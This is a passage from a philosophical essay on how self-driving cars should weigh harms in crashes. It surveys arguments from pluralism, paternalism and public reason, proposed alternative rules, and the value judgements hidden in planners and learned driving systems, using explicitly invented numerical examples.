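The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has done the most to make pluralism a theme in this debate. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), he objects that trolley cases focus on what each of us personally thinks is right, when society has to make a joint decision among people who will go on disagreeing. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview with Justice Everywhere, he compares the disagreement over crash rules to the one over abortion.

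Himmelreich also doubts that cars will often face trolley cases, in which a crash is unavoidable but the car still has enough control to choose a victim. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot choose. If they are working but the car is moving so fast that hitting a wall would kill the passenger, it probably has too little time to do anything useful. At lower speeds it may have a choice, but the wall would only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill them. Himmelreich considers this a poor trolley case because the harms are unequal. For a designer of welfare functions it is the central case, because the car can compare an injury with a death only if somebody has set a weight for the injury.

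Himmelreich's main example in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) is a routine choice rather than an emergency. He asks whether self-driving cars should turn left across oncoming traffic, which is among the most dangerous ordinary manoeuvres in countries that drive on the right. A car can avoid the turn by driving round the block. The difference in risk is negligible for one driver on one trip, but a company that programs a large fleet is setting a policy for all of its cars.

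As an invented example, suppose a fleet makes 100 million such turns a year, each detour takes a minute, and a million detours prevent one injury. Banning the turn would prevent 100 injuries a year and take up about 190 years of passengers' time, or 1.9 years for each injury prevented. On the US Department of Transportation's weights, a typical victim loses the equivalent of roughly 2.2 healthy years to a moderate injury and about seven weeks to a minor one. So if a minute of detour counted as a minute of life lost, the detours would be worth making to prevent moderate injuries but not minor ones. But a minute in a car is not a minute of life lost, and people also disagree about how much it should count.

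Himmelreich thinks a utilitarian would probably let the cars turn left, assuming that quicker journeys create more happiness than detours. He considers it a mistake to derive the policy directly from a moral theory, and he raises three concerns that moral theories tend to leave out. The most familiar is reasonable pluralism. For example, a commuter and a cyclist who has been hit by a turning car may judge the trade-off differently, and each may have good reasons.

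Individual agency would remain a concern even if everyone agreed. Himmelreich draws a comparison with eating meat. If we all came to believe that eating meat is wrong, we would still have to ask whether the law should forbid it, since people should be free, within limits, to act on their own judgement and make some mistakes. Likewise, even if people generally believed that detours are worth the time, it would not follow that a passenger in a hurry must take one.

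Legitimate authority concerns who makes the rule. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat is wrong, a private company would have no authority to regulate what people eat. A company that quietly stopped its cars from turning left might be making a good choice, but it would be regulating traffic even though no one gave it that job.

Himmelreich suggests letting passengers set some of the driving parameters, and wants companies to open decisions about safety and liberty to government regulation or public deliberation. These remedies can conflict. A passenger who chooses the left turn also exposes the oncoming driver to risk, and respecting the passenger's agency gives that driver no say.

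### The argument from paternalism

The philosopher Jason Millar invented the tunnel case, and in his version the child trips and blocks the entrance, so the car must either kill the child or hit the wall and kill its passenger. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he argues that asking how the car should react is not enough, because we must also ask who has the moral authority to decide. His argument runs roughly as follows:

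1. What the car should do in the tunnel case is a deeply personal moral question for the passenger.
2. Except in special circumstances, it is wrong to impose an answer to such a question on someone without their consent.
3. A designer who fixes the car's response imposes an answer on the passenger.
4. So, except in special circumstances, it is wrong for a designer to fix the car's response.

Millar takes the principle about consent from medicine. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether doctors should attempt resuscitation if their heart stops. A doctor who overrides them is guilty of paternalism, even with better medical judgement. Millar regards the tunnel case as the same kind of end-of-life decision. An old driver might always choose to die for a child, and someone devoted to animals might choose to hit the wall to spare a deer.

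Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, extends the argument to devices in general. A device that settles a moral question acts as a proxy for whoever set it, much as a relative may speak for an unconscious patient. Suppose Google's engineers program a car always to protect its passenger, Steve, when the car is not legally at fault. If Steve believes he ought to risk his life for a child, the car would save him against his own convictions. Millar thinks the engineers have wronged Steve even if their setting matches what he wants, because they left him out of the decision. He thinks the need for consent depends on how serious the matter is, as it does in medicine. Many settings are too trivial to require it, and he does not ask that passengers choose a response to every possible crash.

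The obvious difficulty is that a passenger who tells the car to stay in its lane is deciding that the child will die, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life. A reader's comment below *The Tunnel Problem*, the philosopher Roger Crisp's reply to Millar on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's site, offers a better medical comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Nobody would call it paternalism if the doctors refused to let that patient decide.

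Paternalism usually means overriding people for their own good, as when the car saves Steve against his wishes. A car that kills him because the child has more years to live is not paternalistic in this sense, because the designer has sacrificed Steve for someone else. Steve may have a serious complaint about that, but it is closer to Lin's worry about dying for others without having consented.

Millar's argument works best where only the passenger can be hurt. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 30% chance of killing the passenger and will otherwise leave them unharmed, while the other is certain to cause them a severe (MAIS 4) injury. On the Department's weights, the injury counts for 0.266 of a death, so the car injures the passenger. On the more pessimistic survey weights that Spicer and Miller tried, it counts for 0.338, so the car takes the 30% risk of death. Some people would much rather risk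 death than face severe disability, and others would prefer the reverse. No third party has a stake in that choice, so a designer who applies average weights to everyone is making a personal decision for them.

A utilitarian can accept this point without giving up the theory. Utilitarians want to do what is best for people, and how bad an injury is for someone plausibly depends on what that person cares about. When only one person's interests are at stake, a utilitarian designer has good reason to use that person's own weights if they are available to the car. The remaining dispute with Millar is about crashes that endanger several people, where his analogy with medicine supports his view least.

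### Can a collectively chosen rule still be wrong?

If neither designers nor passengers may decide for everyone, the natural alternative is for the public to decide together. Himmelreich (2018) describes setting crash rules as a social choice that needs a compromise between people's values, and calls the problem primarily political rather than moral.

Keeling agrees that a good solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. In economics, a social choice procedure combines everyone's rankings of the options into one collective ranking. If designing crash algorithms were purely a problem of that kind, people's preferences would settle the answer, whatever those preferences were. But the public might agree that cars should give homeless people half the weight of everyone else, and that rule would be wrong however many people supported it.

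Keeling also thinks Himmelreich exaggerates the trouble with moral arguments in politics. Part of the case for outlawing murder and theft is that they are wrong, and hardly anyone objects to the laws for that reason. If killing is worse than letting die, that is a reason to make cars treat the two differently, even in a society that overlooks the distinction.

Keeling's reply defeats the view that whatever the public accepts is right, but Himmelreich may never have held that view. In 2020 he warned against leaving such questions to majority opinion, and he pointed to evidence that drivers yield to pedestrians differently depending on the pedestrians' race. Keeling's own position also has a gap, because someone has to judge which collective decisions are immoral. If a utilitarian and a Kantian each apply their own theory, they will reject different rules, which brings back the disagreement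 that politics was meant to settle.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas*, go further than Himmelreich in separating politics from morality. They think a moral question is about what I should do, given that other people's interests matter in their own right, while a political question is about what we should do, given our ends and means. A parliament that regulates crash software faces the political question, so it should serve the community's ends and treat citizens' moral convictions as facts to take into account, without trying to find out which are true.

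Their best argument is a thought experiment in which philosophers have discovered the correct moral theory and report its verdict on crashes to parliament. Other experts would still send parliament contrary advice. The legislators would have to decide what to do about the conflict, and they could not settle it by appealing to a theory that half the experts reject.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues expect that a parliament could reasonably tell cars to protect pedestrians in most cases, since pedestrians are the weaker party. They don't think this is unfair to passengers, because anyone may walk one day and ride the next. But some people ride far more than they walk, and others can hardly ever afford to ride. A deeper problem is that Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues judge a legislature by how well it serves its community's ends, which offers little protection to a minority. If those ends put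 drivers' freedom well above pedestrians' safety, the legislature does its job well by serving them, and a pedestrian who objects can appeal only to morality, which on this view legislators are not there to debate.

Brändle and Schmidt take a position between Keeling's and the purely political one. They agree with Keeling that crash rules need a moral justification, but they want it to start from moral commitments that all reasonable citizens already share, not from a private theory. Justifying a rule and making it acceptable to the public then become a single task.

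The shared commitments form what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks accept the same political principle for their own reasons. A Kantian may hold that the state must never treat people as mere objects because human dignity forbids it. A utilitarian can accept the same principle as a public rule because a society that follows it will be happier overall, even if breaking it would sometimes do more good. Neither would drop the principle if they gained more power, so their agreement is more than a truce.

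Shared commitments can conflict, so people need a way of fitting them together. Reflective equilibrium is the method of going back and forth between principles and judgements about cases, and revising either, until they support each other. It is "wide" if it takes in all the relevant considerations and background theories, and "full" if the commitments it starts from and ends with are also ones that all reasonable citizens share. Brändle and Schmidt describe how it would work for self-driving cars:

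1. Find out which commitments people share, using surveys, existing law and philosophical argument.
2. Gather those that bear on crashes and look for conflicts, such as the one between a right to mobility and the principle that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others.
3. Work out different ways of resolving the conflicts, treating no commitment as immune to revision.
4. Adopt the most plausible system as a whole, and reopen it if new arguments or experience count against it.

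A crash rule is justified if it belongs to that system. Brändle and Schmidt think the rules could be quite specific in a society that shares a great deal. For example, a car might have to keep its direction unless swerving would significantly reduce the risk to whoever is worst off.

### What shared commitments would settle about injury weights

This method would probably settle several of the value judgements in the formula. Reasonable citizens can agree that people matter more than parked cars, that a rich person's death is no worse than a poor person's, and that a severe injury is worse than a moderate one. They could also rule out a car that ignores injuries or treats a bruise as equal to a death. They would easily accept the US Department of Transportation's policy of valuing every death equally, whatever the victim's income, which doesn't depend on a utilitarian premise.

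Shared principles would not settle the numbers. In the choice between one death and three severe injuries, everyone may agree that severe injuries are very bad and that death is usually worse. But that agreement doesn't determine whether a severe injury should count as 0.266 or 0.338 of a death, and the first weight leads the car to injure three people while the second leads it to kill one. Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that citizens who share a commitment may give it different weight. They recommend further empirical research, which could show how far people differ but could not make them agree.

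The dispute about adding up harms is just as hard. Utilitarians and followers of Scanlon can both be reasonable, and no weight for a minor injury is a compromise between their views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* lists incompleteness and indeterminacy among the standard objections to such theories, and injury weights are a good example of these problems.

If people in a society agree on too little to settle the weights, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap. That would avoid an official table of weights, but traffic law relies on drivers to interpret instructions like "slow down", so an engineer would still have to decide by how much. Brändle and Schmidt also find the stopgap unsatisfying because machines could follow better rules than people can. They accept that deep enough disagreement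 might justify banning the cars.

Rawls offers a less drastic option, because he did not expect public reason to yield one answer to every question. When several answers are reasonable, citizens may vote, and the result is legitimate even for those who preferred another answer. People who disagree about 0.266 and 0.338 might still agree that a public body should choose a weight within that range, publish its reasons and revise the weight when asked to. This procedure would narrow the complaint considerably, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks the whole range is wrong or who rejects adding up injuries at all.

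### Does the objection assume moral relativism?

Relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to a person or a culture. A relativist could hardly make the argument from legitimacy, because its central premise is about what every society owes to people who disagree. The argument is also compatible with there being a correct set of weights. Himmelreich notes that some moral theories rest on better arguments than others, and adds that even if one theory were uniquely well supported, we should not rush to implement its answer. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues state that they are not relativists.

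Millar denies that the tunnel case has a right answer. Crisp replies that this is hard to reconcile with Millar's refusal to allow settings that swerve only for men. If some settings are wrong, it seems more natural to suppose that one of the others is right and we do not know which. Crisp thinks this ignorance might still justify leaving the choice to individuals. Millar's medical analogy does not depend on denying that there is a right answer either, since a patient may refuse treatment even when the doctor is right that it would help.

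The utilitarian's best answer is to grant all this and point out that insisting on legitimacy could let more people die. Suppose the utilitarian formula is correct and would prevent 100 more deaths a year than the best rule everyone could accept. Under the accepted rule, those 100 people die so that others need not live under a rule they reject. A critic who isn't a relativist has to say that this is worth it, and a utilitarian will ask why other people's objections to a formula should matter more than the victims' lives.

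Critics can reply that anyone confident in a doctrine could argue the same way. A religious government might believe that its laws save souls, and that saving souls matters more than saving 100 lives. A utilitarian can partly answer this by counting the consequences of disagreement. People who resent a rule may refuse to use the cars or sabotage them, and experts who feel sure of their formula are sometimes wrong. These are good utilitarian reasons to consult the public, but only as long as consultation does more good than harm.

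### Would the objection condemn speed limits too?

A government that sets a speed limit of 50 km/h where 30 would save lives accepts more deaths in exchange for shorter travel times, and citizens disagree about that trade. Spending on crash barriers involves a similarly contested trade, as does the $14.2 million value that the US Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death. If contested weights make a rule illegitimate, these policies seem illegitimate too. This is the best utilitarian answer to the argument from legitimacy, because almost nobody would give up speed limits.

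Importance does not distinguish crash rules from speed limits. A critic might argue that it does, since Rawls applied public reason mainly to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and speed limits look like ordinary legislation. Brändle and Schmidt count crash rules among the weightier matters because they bear on the rights to life and bodily integrity. But speed limits bear on those rights too, and they surely affect many more people than unavoidable crashes do.

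A more promising reply is that speed limits pass the test. Any reasonable person can see that roads need some limit and that no limit will suit everybody. Elected bodies, or officials who answer to them, set and publish the limit, and people who think it is too high can campaign to lower it. None of this depends on utilitarianism, even if the officials add up costs and benefits. On this reading, the objection applies to weights that a company picks in private, or that a government defends only by appeal to a theory many citizens reject, but not to all trade-offs between lives.

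The reply preserves the objection but weakens it. A legislature could adopt a harm-minimising formula as it adopts a speed limit, for public reasons such as equal concern for everyone on the road. It would then be false that only utilitarians could justify the formula. A critic who still objected would have to say that the formula is unjust or violates someone's rights. Those may be good objections, but they concern what the rule does to people, and a critic could raise them no matter who made the rule.

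Seat belt laws pose a similar problem for Millar's argument from paternalism. Most countries make people wear seat belts, largely for their own protection, and most people accept this paternalism. Millar can answer that buckling a belt is a minor imposition and involves no deeply personal moral question. That seems right, but it means the argument applies only to the gravest choices a car might make and leaves much of ordinary driving, possibly including left turns, to the designer.

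### Is pluralism a contested value as well?

The demand that rules be justifiable to all reasonable citizens is itself a moral claim that reasonable people dispute. Utilitarians think rules should do the most good, whether or not everyone could accept the reasons for them, and some religious believers think the state should be guided by the truth. This leads to the objection that the demand does not meet its own standard, which *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason* attributes to Joseph Raz, Steven Wall, Allen Buchanan and David Enoch, among others.

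Defenders can avoid the contradiction by counting only people who accept the demand as reasonable. No one then owes a justification to a utilitarian who rejects it. This makes the principle consistent, but a critic whose original objection was that the formula ignores dissenters is in a weak position to exclude some of them by definition.

A better defence is that the demand is a standard for judging coercive rules, not a coercive rule itself, so it need not meet its own standard. A teacher can say in English that every exam answer must be in French. This removes the contradiction, but the standard still needs an argument. Defenders usually appeal to respect for people as capable of judging for themselves, an attractive value but not a neutral one. Brändle and Schmidt concede that their case for public reason may not convince someone who has thought seriously about legitimacy and holds a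 different view of it.

The utilitarian can therefore make the same objection to her critics. Someone who forbids harm minimisation because others reject it is also acting on a contested value, and people may die as a result. If a utilitarian's daughter is killed by a car following a rule that is more widely acceptable but less effective at reducing harm, the utilitarian has had to live under a morality she does not share.

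## Can any car avoid taking a stand?

Even if a designer left out the crash algorithm to avoid imposing a morality on anyone, the car would still do something when a collision was coming, and whatever it did would endanger some people more than others. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who opposes utilitarian crash rules, accepts this in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He thinks companies can fairly say that they are not programming trolley problems, but he also thinks it is fair to ask what their cars would do in one.

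Utilitarians can use this as a general reply to the charge of dogmatism. Every car's software distributes harm among people on the road in some way. If some set of weights would have produced the same driving, a designer who refuses to state any weights has only hidden them.

### The weights implied by speed and spacing

Suppose a company has to choose a speed for its cars on a one-kilometre street with parked vehicles on both sides. The death figures below are invented, and the example leaves out injuries.

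| Speed | Time on the street | Pedestrians killed per billion trips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 72 seconds | 11 |
| 40 km/h | 90 seconds | 5 |
| 30 km/h | 120 seconds | 2 |

Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h adds 18 seconds to each trip and prevents six deaths in a billion trips, or about 95 years of travel time for each death prevented. Slowing again to 30 km/h adds about 317 years for each further death prevented. So a company that chooses 40 km/h acts, perhaps without anyone having considered the trade-off, as if preventing a death were worth more than 95 years of passengers' time but less than 317. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death prevented, 40 km/h is the cheapest of the three speeds only if an hour of a passenger's time is worth between $5.11 and $17.04.

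Spacing involves a similar trade between road users. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a motorcyclist approaches in the opposite lane. If the car passes one metre from the cyclist, it has a six in a billion chance of killing the cyclist and a one in a billion chance of killing the motorcyclist (these numbers are also invented). At 1.5 metres, the chances are two and three in a billion. Moving over would reduce the cyclist's risk by twice as much as it would increase the motorcyclist's, so a car that stays at one metre drives as if the motorcyclist's life counted at least twice as much as the cyclist's.

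Some research planners make such trade-offs explicit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which describes the Munich planner, treats mobility, safety and comfort as goals that designers must weigh by setting parameters. In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019), one setting limits how much risk the planner may accept. With a low limit, the simulated car took longer to turn left because it waited until it was more certain. With a high limit, it sometimes acted on a wrong prediction of another driver's intentions and completed fewer turns successfully.

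*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* tests what happens when a designer changes whose risk a self-driving car's planner minimises. In 683 simulated scenarios, the planner minimised its own car's risk, other road users' risk, or both with equal weight. At one T-junction, the car turned left before another vehicle arrived when the planner minimised only its own car's risk, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other two settings. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, weighting both equally raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%.

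Even a routine calculation can carry a value judgement. This planner divides the total risk by the number of other road users before comparing it with goals such as travel efficiency. Unless someone adjusts the other settings to compensate, the same risk to a cyclist counts a tenth as much against the car's progress when the cyclist is one of ten road users nearby as when the cyclist is alone.

The critics can answer this without demanding that a rule affect everyone equally. Rawls thought no political arrangement could be neutral in its effects, and asked only that its justification not depend on one contested doctrine. A speed of 40 km/h trades pedestrians' safety for passengers' time, but people with very different moral views might all accept it. The better test of a supposedly neutral policy is therefore how many contested beliefs someone must hold to accept it.

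### Brake and never swerve

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a car facing an unavoidable collision should always brake in a straight line if no other vehicle is involved. The argument rests mostly on the limited grip of tyres, which braking and steering both use. A car that swerves can't brake as hard, and it skids if it needs more grip than the tyres have.

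Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), ten metres from some pedestrians, and can brake at 8 m/s². If it brakes in a straight line, it hits them at $\sqrt{15^2-2\times 8\times 10}\approx 8.1$ m/s, or 29 km/h. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem a swerve that uses 60% of the grip leaves 80% for braking. If the swerving car hits somebody else after the same ten metres, it hits them at about 35 km/h.

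Davnall gives other reasons too. Pedestrians can predict the path of a car that keeps straight, whereas a swerving car might hit them as they jump out of the way. Sensors can't reliably count people standing behind one another. A car that spins may also hit something sideways, and at 30 mph a side impact kills about 25% of drivers, compared with 3% for a frontal one.

If braking in a straight line is the least risky option no matter who is in the way, utilitarians and Kantians can both accept it, and nobody has to weigh one pedestrian against another. A rule to brake in a straight line would then require far fewer contested moral assumptions than a welfare function.

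But physics doesn't settle every case. Davnall quotes research finding that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. At that rate, the extra 6 km/h in the example would raise each person's risk by roughly three-quarters. Swerving away from three people and into one would still reduce expected deaths, if the car kept its grip and had counted correctly. Davnall doubts that a car could determine either of these things, but better sensors might change that. A designer who kept the rule even then would be taking the moral position that a car must not endanger a bystander to save people in its path, however many there are.

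The rule favours people beside the road over people in it. It usually also favours the car's occupants, since hitting a pedestrian is much less dangerous for them than hitting a wall. In Millar's tunnel case, with the invented chances of death used earlier, braking straight leads to the same choice as a formula that gives the occupant triple weight.

Crashes with several vehicles are harder. Davnall imagines a loose tarpaulin landing in front of a car with a large truck close behind. Braking hard to avoid the tarpaulin could get the occupants hurt, but a car that judged which objects were worth hitting might misjudge a person. Davnall leans towards caution about whatever is ahead, but admits that this will sometimes cause more harm.

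Many people seem to like the rule. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants preferred a car to stay in its lane even when it had an 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian there. They did not know how likely the car was to hit a bystander if it swerved.

### Choose at random

The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum proposes that a car should pick at random when it must "choose" whose life to protect. In Orange's *Randomness*, he says this removes the machine from ethical judgement, though it doesn't erase the harm. Even if so, the people who decided that the car should pick at random are still subject to ethical judgement.

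A coin toss favours the smaller group. If a car must kill either one person or five, tossing a coin gives the one person an even chance of survival, but it raises the expected number of deaths to three, from one if the car always saved the five. The philosopher John Taurek would approve, but most people would not. A lottery weighted by group size would save the five with a probability of five in six, which lowers the expected deaths to about 1.7, but the designer would have to defend that choice too.

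When the software chooses at random, each person's risk also depends on how engineers list the options. In the tunnel case, suppose staying in the lane gives the child an 80% chance of dying and hitting the wall gives the occupant a 50% chance. If the software picks "stay" or "swerve" with equal probability, the child's chance of dying is 40% and the occupant's is 25%. If it lists the wall to the left of the entrance and the wall to the right as separate options, and picks one of the three with equal probability, the child's chance falls to 27% and the occupant's rises to 33%.

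Nobody would want a car to choose at random between bruising one person and killing another. The designer must therefore decide which harms are similar enough to leave to chance, which requires some of the same judgements about severity as a welfare function. Vice lists random choice, as a "neutrality principle", among seven policies for a car in a dilemma, but denies that there is any value-free way to choose between the policies.

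### Follow the law

Gerdes would base the car's ethics on traffic law and related court decisions. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes wrote with collaborators at Ford, proposes three rules in order of priority: the car must maintain its duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

If a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid it when the other lane is empty, because avoiding harm ranks above obeying the traffic code. The car must not cross when another vehicle is coming, because that would breach the duty of care owed to the other driver, but it must still do everything else it physically can to avoid the cyclist. Gerdes describes this as resolving the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else.

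This policy favours people who obey the rules over people who break them, however many people are in each group. A car could not endanger one law-abiding driver to save five people who had stepped out against a red light. Gerdes argues that drivers who meet their own duties are entitled to expect safe travel, and that nobody can predict the results of a crash well enough to do the utilitarian sum. Many people will find the first argument attractive, but it depends on a strong position on fault, which the parents of a small child who ran into the road might well reject.

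The policy gives less guidance when nobody is at fault, as in the mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes that Gerdes mentions. If a tree falls and the car must endanger one of two people, it owes both the same care and can't choose between them based on fault.

Ordinary driving needs numbers too. The Uniform Vehicle Code, on which American states base their traffic laws, requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, and D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must turn this phrase into a number. One way to do so is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. For two cars travelling at the same speed $v$, a simplified version of its minimum gap is

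$$d = v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v^2}{2B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, $b$ is how hard it will brake, and $B$ is the hardest braking it should expect from the car in front. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and $b$ at 4 m/s², the gap is 52 metres if $B$ is 8 m/s² and 39 metres if $B$ is 6 m/s². Someone has to decide how rare an emergency stop the car should guard against, and longer gaps mean fewer cars fit on the road. Gerdes accepts in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that such translations leave developers some freedom to differ.

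Following the law therefore involves at least as many contested positions as using a welfare function. The law's advantage is that legislatures and courts adopted most of these positions in public and can revise them. D'Amato and colleagues add that a change to the traffic code would directly change how law-abiding automated cars drive, whereas human drivers often ignore the rules. This answers much of the complaint about legitimacy, except where engineers have to choose the numbers themselves.

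### Have no ethics settings

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović argues that cars should have no rules for choosing one human life over another. The first reason, a Kantian one, is that a car programmed to sacrifice someone for a larger group uses that person merely as a means. The second is meant to appeal to utilitarians, who generally oppose killing a healthy hospital visitor to give the visitor's organs to five patients, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks cars programmed to sacrifice whoever was outnumbered would cause similar fear in more people, since almost everyone uses the roads.

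Bracanović concedes that a mandatory rule to minimise harm would save more lives. In one hypothetical case, cars without ethics settings eliminate 80% of road deaths and cars with them eliminate all of them. Bracanović would still leave the settings out. In a country with 30,000 road deaths a year, that would mean accepting 6,000 deaths that the settings would have prevented. No real crash rule could prevent nearly that many, but the example shows how much harm the principle might have to justify.

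The argument from fear is also uncertain. People already live with the chance of dying on the road, and a rule that reduced that chance might reassure them. Bracanović replies that one could defend the organ scheme in the same way, and that people may care about other things more than their statistical safety. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how people would react, and Bracanović supports it with a conceptual comparison, not evidence.

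A car without ethics settings favours whoever the rest of its software happens to protect, and the result need not be random. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), the philosopher Peter Singer says that biased training data and cameras make some systems less reliable at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians. A car with such a system could put them in more danger even though nobody had given them a lower weight.

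This policy avoids having to say how many broken legs are as bad as a death, but only by taking another contested position. It assumes that programming a car to sacrifice someone is worse than letting more people die, which many utilitarians deny.

### Are dilemmas too rare to matter?

If unavoidable crashes almost never happen, designers might reasonably worry about other things. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) argues that if self-driving cars cut deaths by 90%, they will also cut trolley situations by 90%, so companies should deploy them as soon as possible. Trolley situations would probably become much rarer, but the two figures need not match, since cars might prevent the easy crashes and leave more of the hard ones.

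Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks that trolley cases distract people from the places where values really enter the software. Roff expects self-driving cars to use partially observed Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The software estimates how likely each possible state of the world is, and looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward, called its value:

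$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Someone has to define the rewards. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of 1 for each second of delay and 100,000 for killing a pedestrian. Ignoring $\gamma$, the car will wait another second only if doing so reduces the chance of a death by more than one in 100,000. These penalties make a life worth only 28 hours of delay, whereas driving at 40 km/h in the earlier example implied at least 95 years. The car applies these numbers at every junction, whether or not it ever meets a dilemma.

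Roff's argument is therefore a good reason to spend less time on trolley cases, but it supports the claim that no car is neutral.

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, find another value judgement in the training data. They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of it should show unavoidable crashes. One wants the car to do the right thing in such a crash, while the other fears that training for crashes will make the car worse at avoiding them. As an invented example, suppose that a car trained only on ordinary driving causes 100 deaths a year in avoidable crashes and 20 in unavoidable ones. Adding unavoidable crashes to the training cuts the deaths in those crashes to 10 but raises the deaths in avoidable ones to 115, so the total rises from 120 to 125. Someone who wants to save the most lives should leave unavoidable crashes out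 of the training, even if the car will then occasionally hit five people when it could have hit one.

Keeling responds to a related argument by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas are very unlikely to make cars better at it. Keeling agrees that the dilemmas won't help engineers build better cars, but thinks they can test whether avoiding harm is all that matters. A surgeon who killed one patient and used the organs to save five others would reduce deaths, yet most people think this would be wrong. Keeling compares such cases to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that don't exist but helps explain how real ones behave. A trolley case can likewise help show what belongs in a car's utility function, even if no car ever encounters one.

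Keeling's answer is compatible with Basl and Behrends's view. Both of their programmers could test a principle about saving lives on trolley cases, accept it, and then find that the best way to follow it was to train the car on something else. The rarity of dilemmas is still relevant to the charge of dogmatism, because a contested weight that affects ten deaths a year matters much less than a contested speed that affects thousands.

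### When nobody writes the weights down

A system like Tesla's learns from recordings of human driving, so nobody enters a penalty for delay or death. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* (2024) describes such learning as an implicit way of aligning the car with human goals. Elluswamy presented Tesla's system at a computer vision workshop in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). According to Teslarati, Tesla's fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and its software selects the most valuable samples for training. Engineers then test new versions in a simulator that is itself a neural network.

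In its simplest form, learning by imitation means adjusting the network until it drives as much as possible like the people in the recordings. Suppose 70% of those drivers pass cyclists at one metre and 30% at 1.5 metres. A network that can give only one answer will pass at 1.15 metres if engineers train it to minimise the average squared error, and at one metre if they train it to minimise the average absolute error. If the engineers discard half of the closer passes as bad driving, the network trained on squared error will pass at 1.23 metres instead. Real systems are more elaborate, but engineers still have to choose the recordings and the measure of error. In the example with the motorcyclist, these choices would shift danger from one person to another, even if nobody had mentioned either of them.

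The best argument for learning from human drivers is that ordinary driving reflects many small compromises between people with different values. Copying it may be less dogmatic than applying one engineering team's formula. But Tesla's recordings come from people who drive Teslas, and a pedestrian who never drives influences them only as someone drivers react to. Drivers may also often do things they would not defend. Gerdes rejects the idea that automated cars should speed because people do, and told Stanford HAI that it has no basis in law.

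Imitating human drivers helps least in a crash, because recordings of human driving contain few crashes and the drivers in those few had no time to think. Basl and Behrends point out that a car that has never trained on such situations will still behave in some way when it meets one, although nobody designed that behaviour.

A system that learns from data therefore still involves a value judgement, even though nobody writes the weights. Several people share responsibility for it, including those who select the data, those who decide what counts as passing a test and those who approve the release. Their judgement may be harder to challenge than a formula, because a critic can't point to a number and ask who chose it. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) recommends the opposite, building systems that detect conflicts between values and reason about them openly.

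Engineers could still estimate some of the weights from how a learned system drives. They could put the car behind a simulated cyclist, vary the danger to an oncoming motorcyclist, and record how far the car moves over. If it moves over until each further reduction in the cyclist's risk would raise the motorcyclist's by half as much, it is driving as if the motorcyclist counted double. The test would need reliable estimates of both risks, and the estimated weight might change from one street to the next. Even so, publishing the results would let cyclists see the weight and object to it.

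## Should owners choose, or can one rule be justified to all of them?

If engineers published the weights implied by their cars' driving, a cyclist might object that the weight on cyclists is too low, while a passenger might object that it is too high. One response is to give up on a common answer and let whoever owns or rides in a car choose its crash rule, which is called a personal ethics setting. Under a mandatory ethics setting, the state instead imposes one rule on every car.

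Personal settings answer the charge of dogmatism most directly, because passengers no longer have to accept an engineer's values. But a crash rule also affects people outside the car. Some philosophers therefore defend a mandatory rule of minimising harm, and argue that people with quite different moral views would agree to it out of self-interest. If they are right, a government could justify the rule to everyone without asking anyone to become a utilitarian.

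### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that lets the passenger choose one of three modes. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers, and in impartial mode it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. A passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board.

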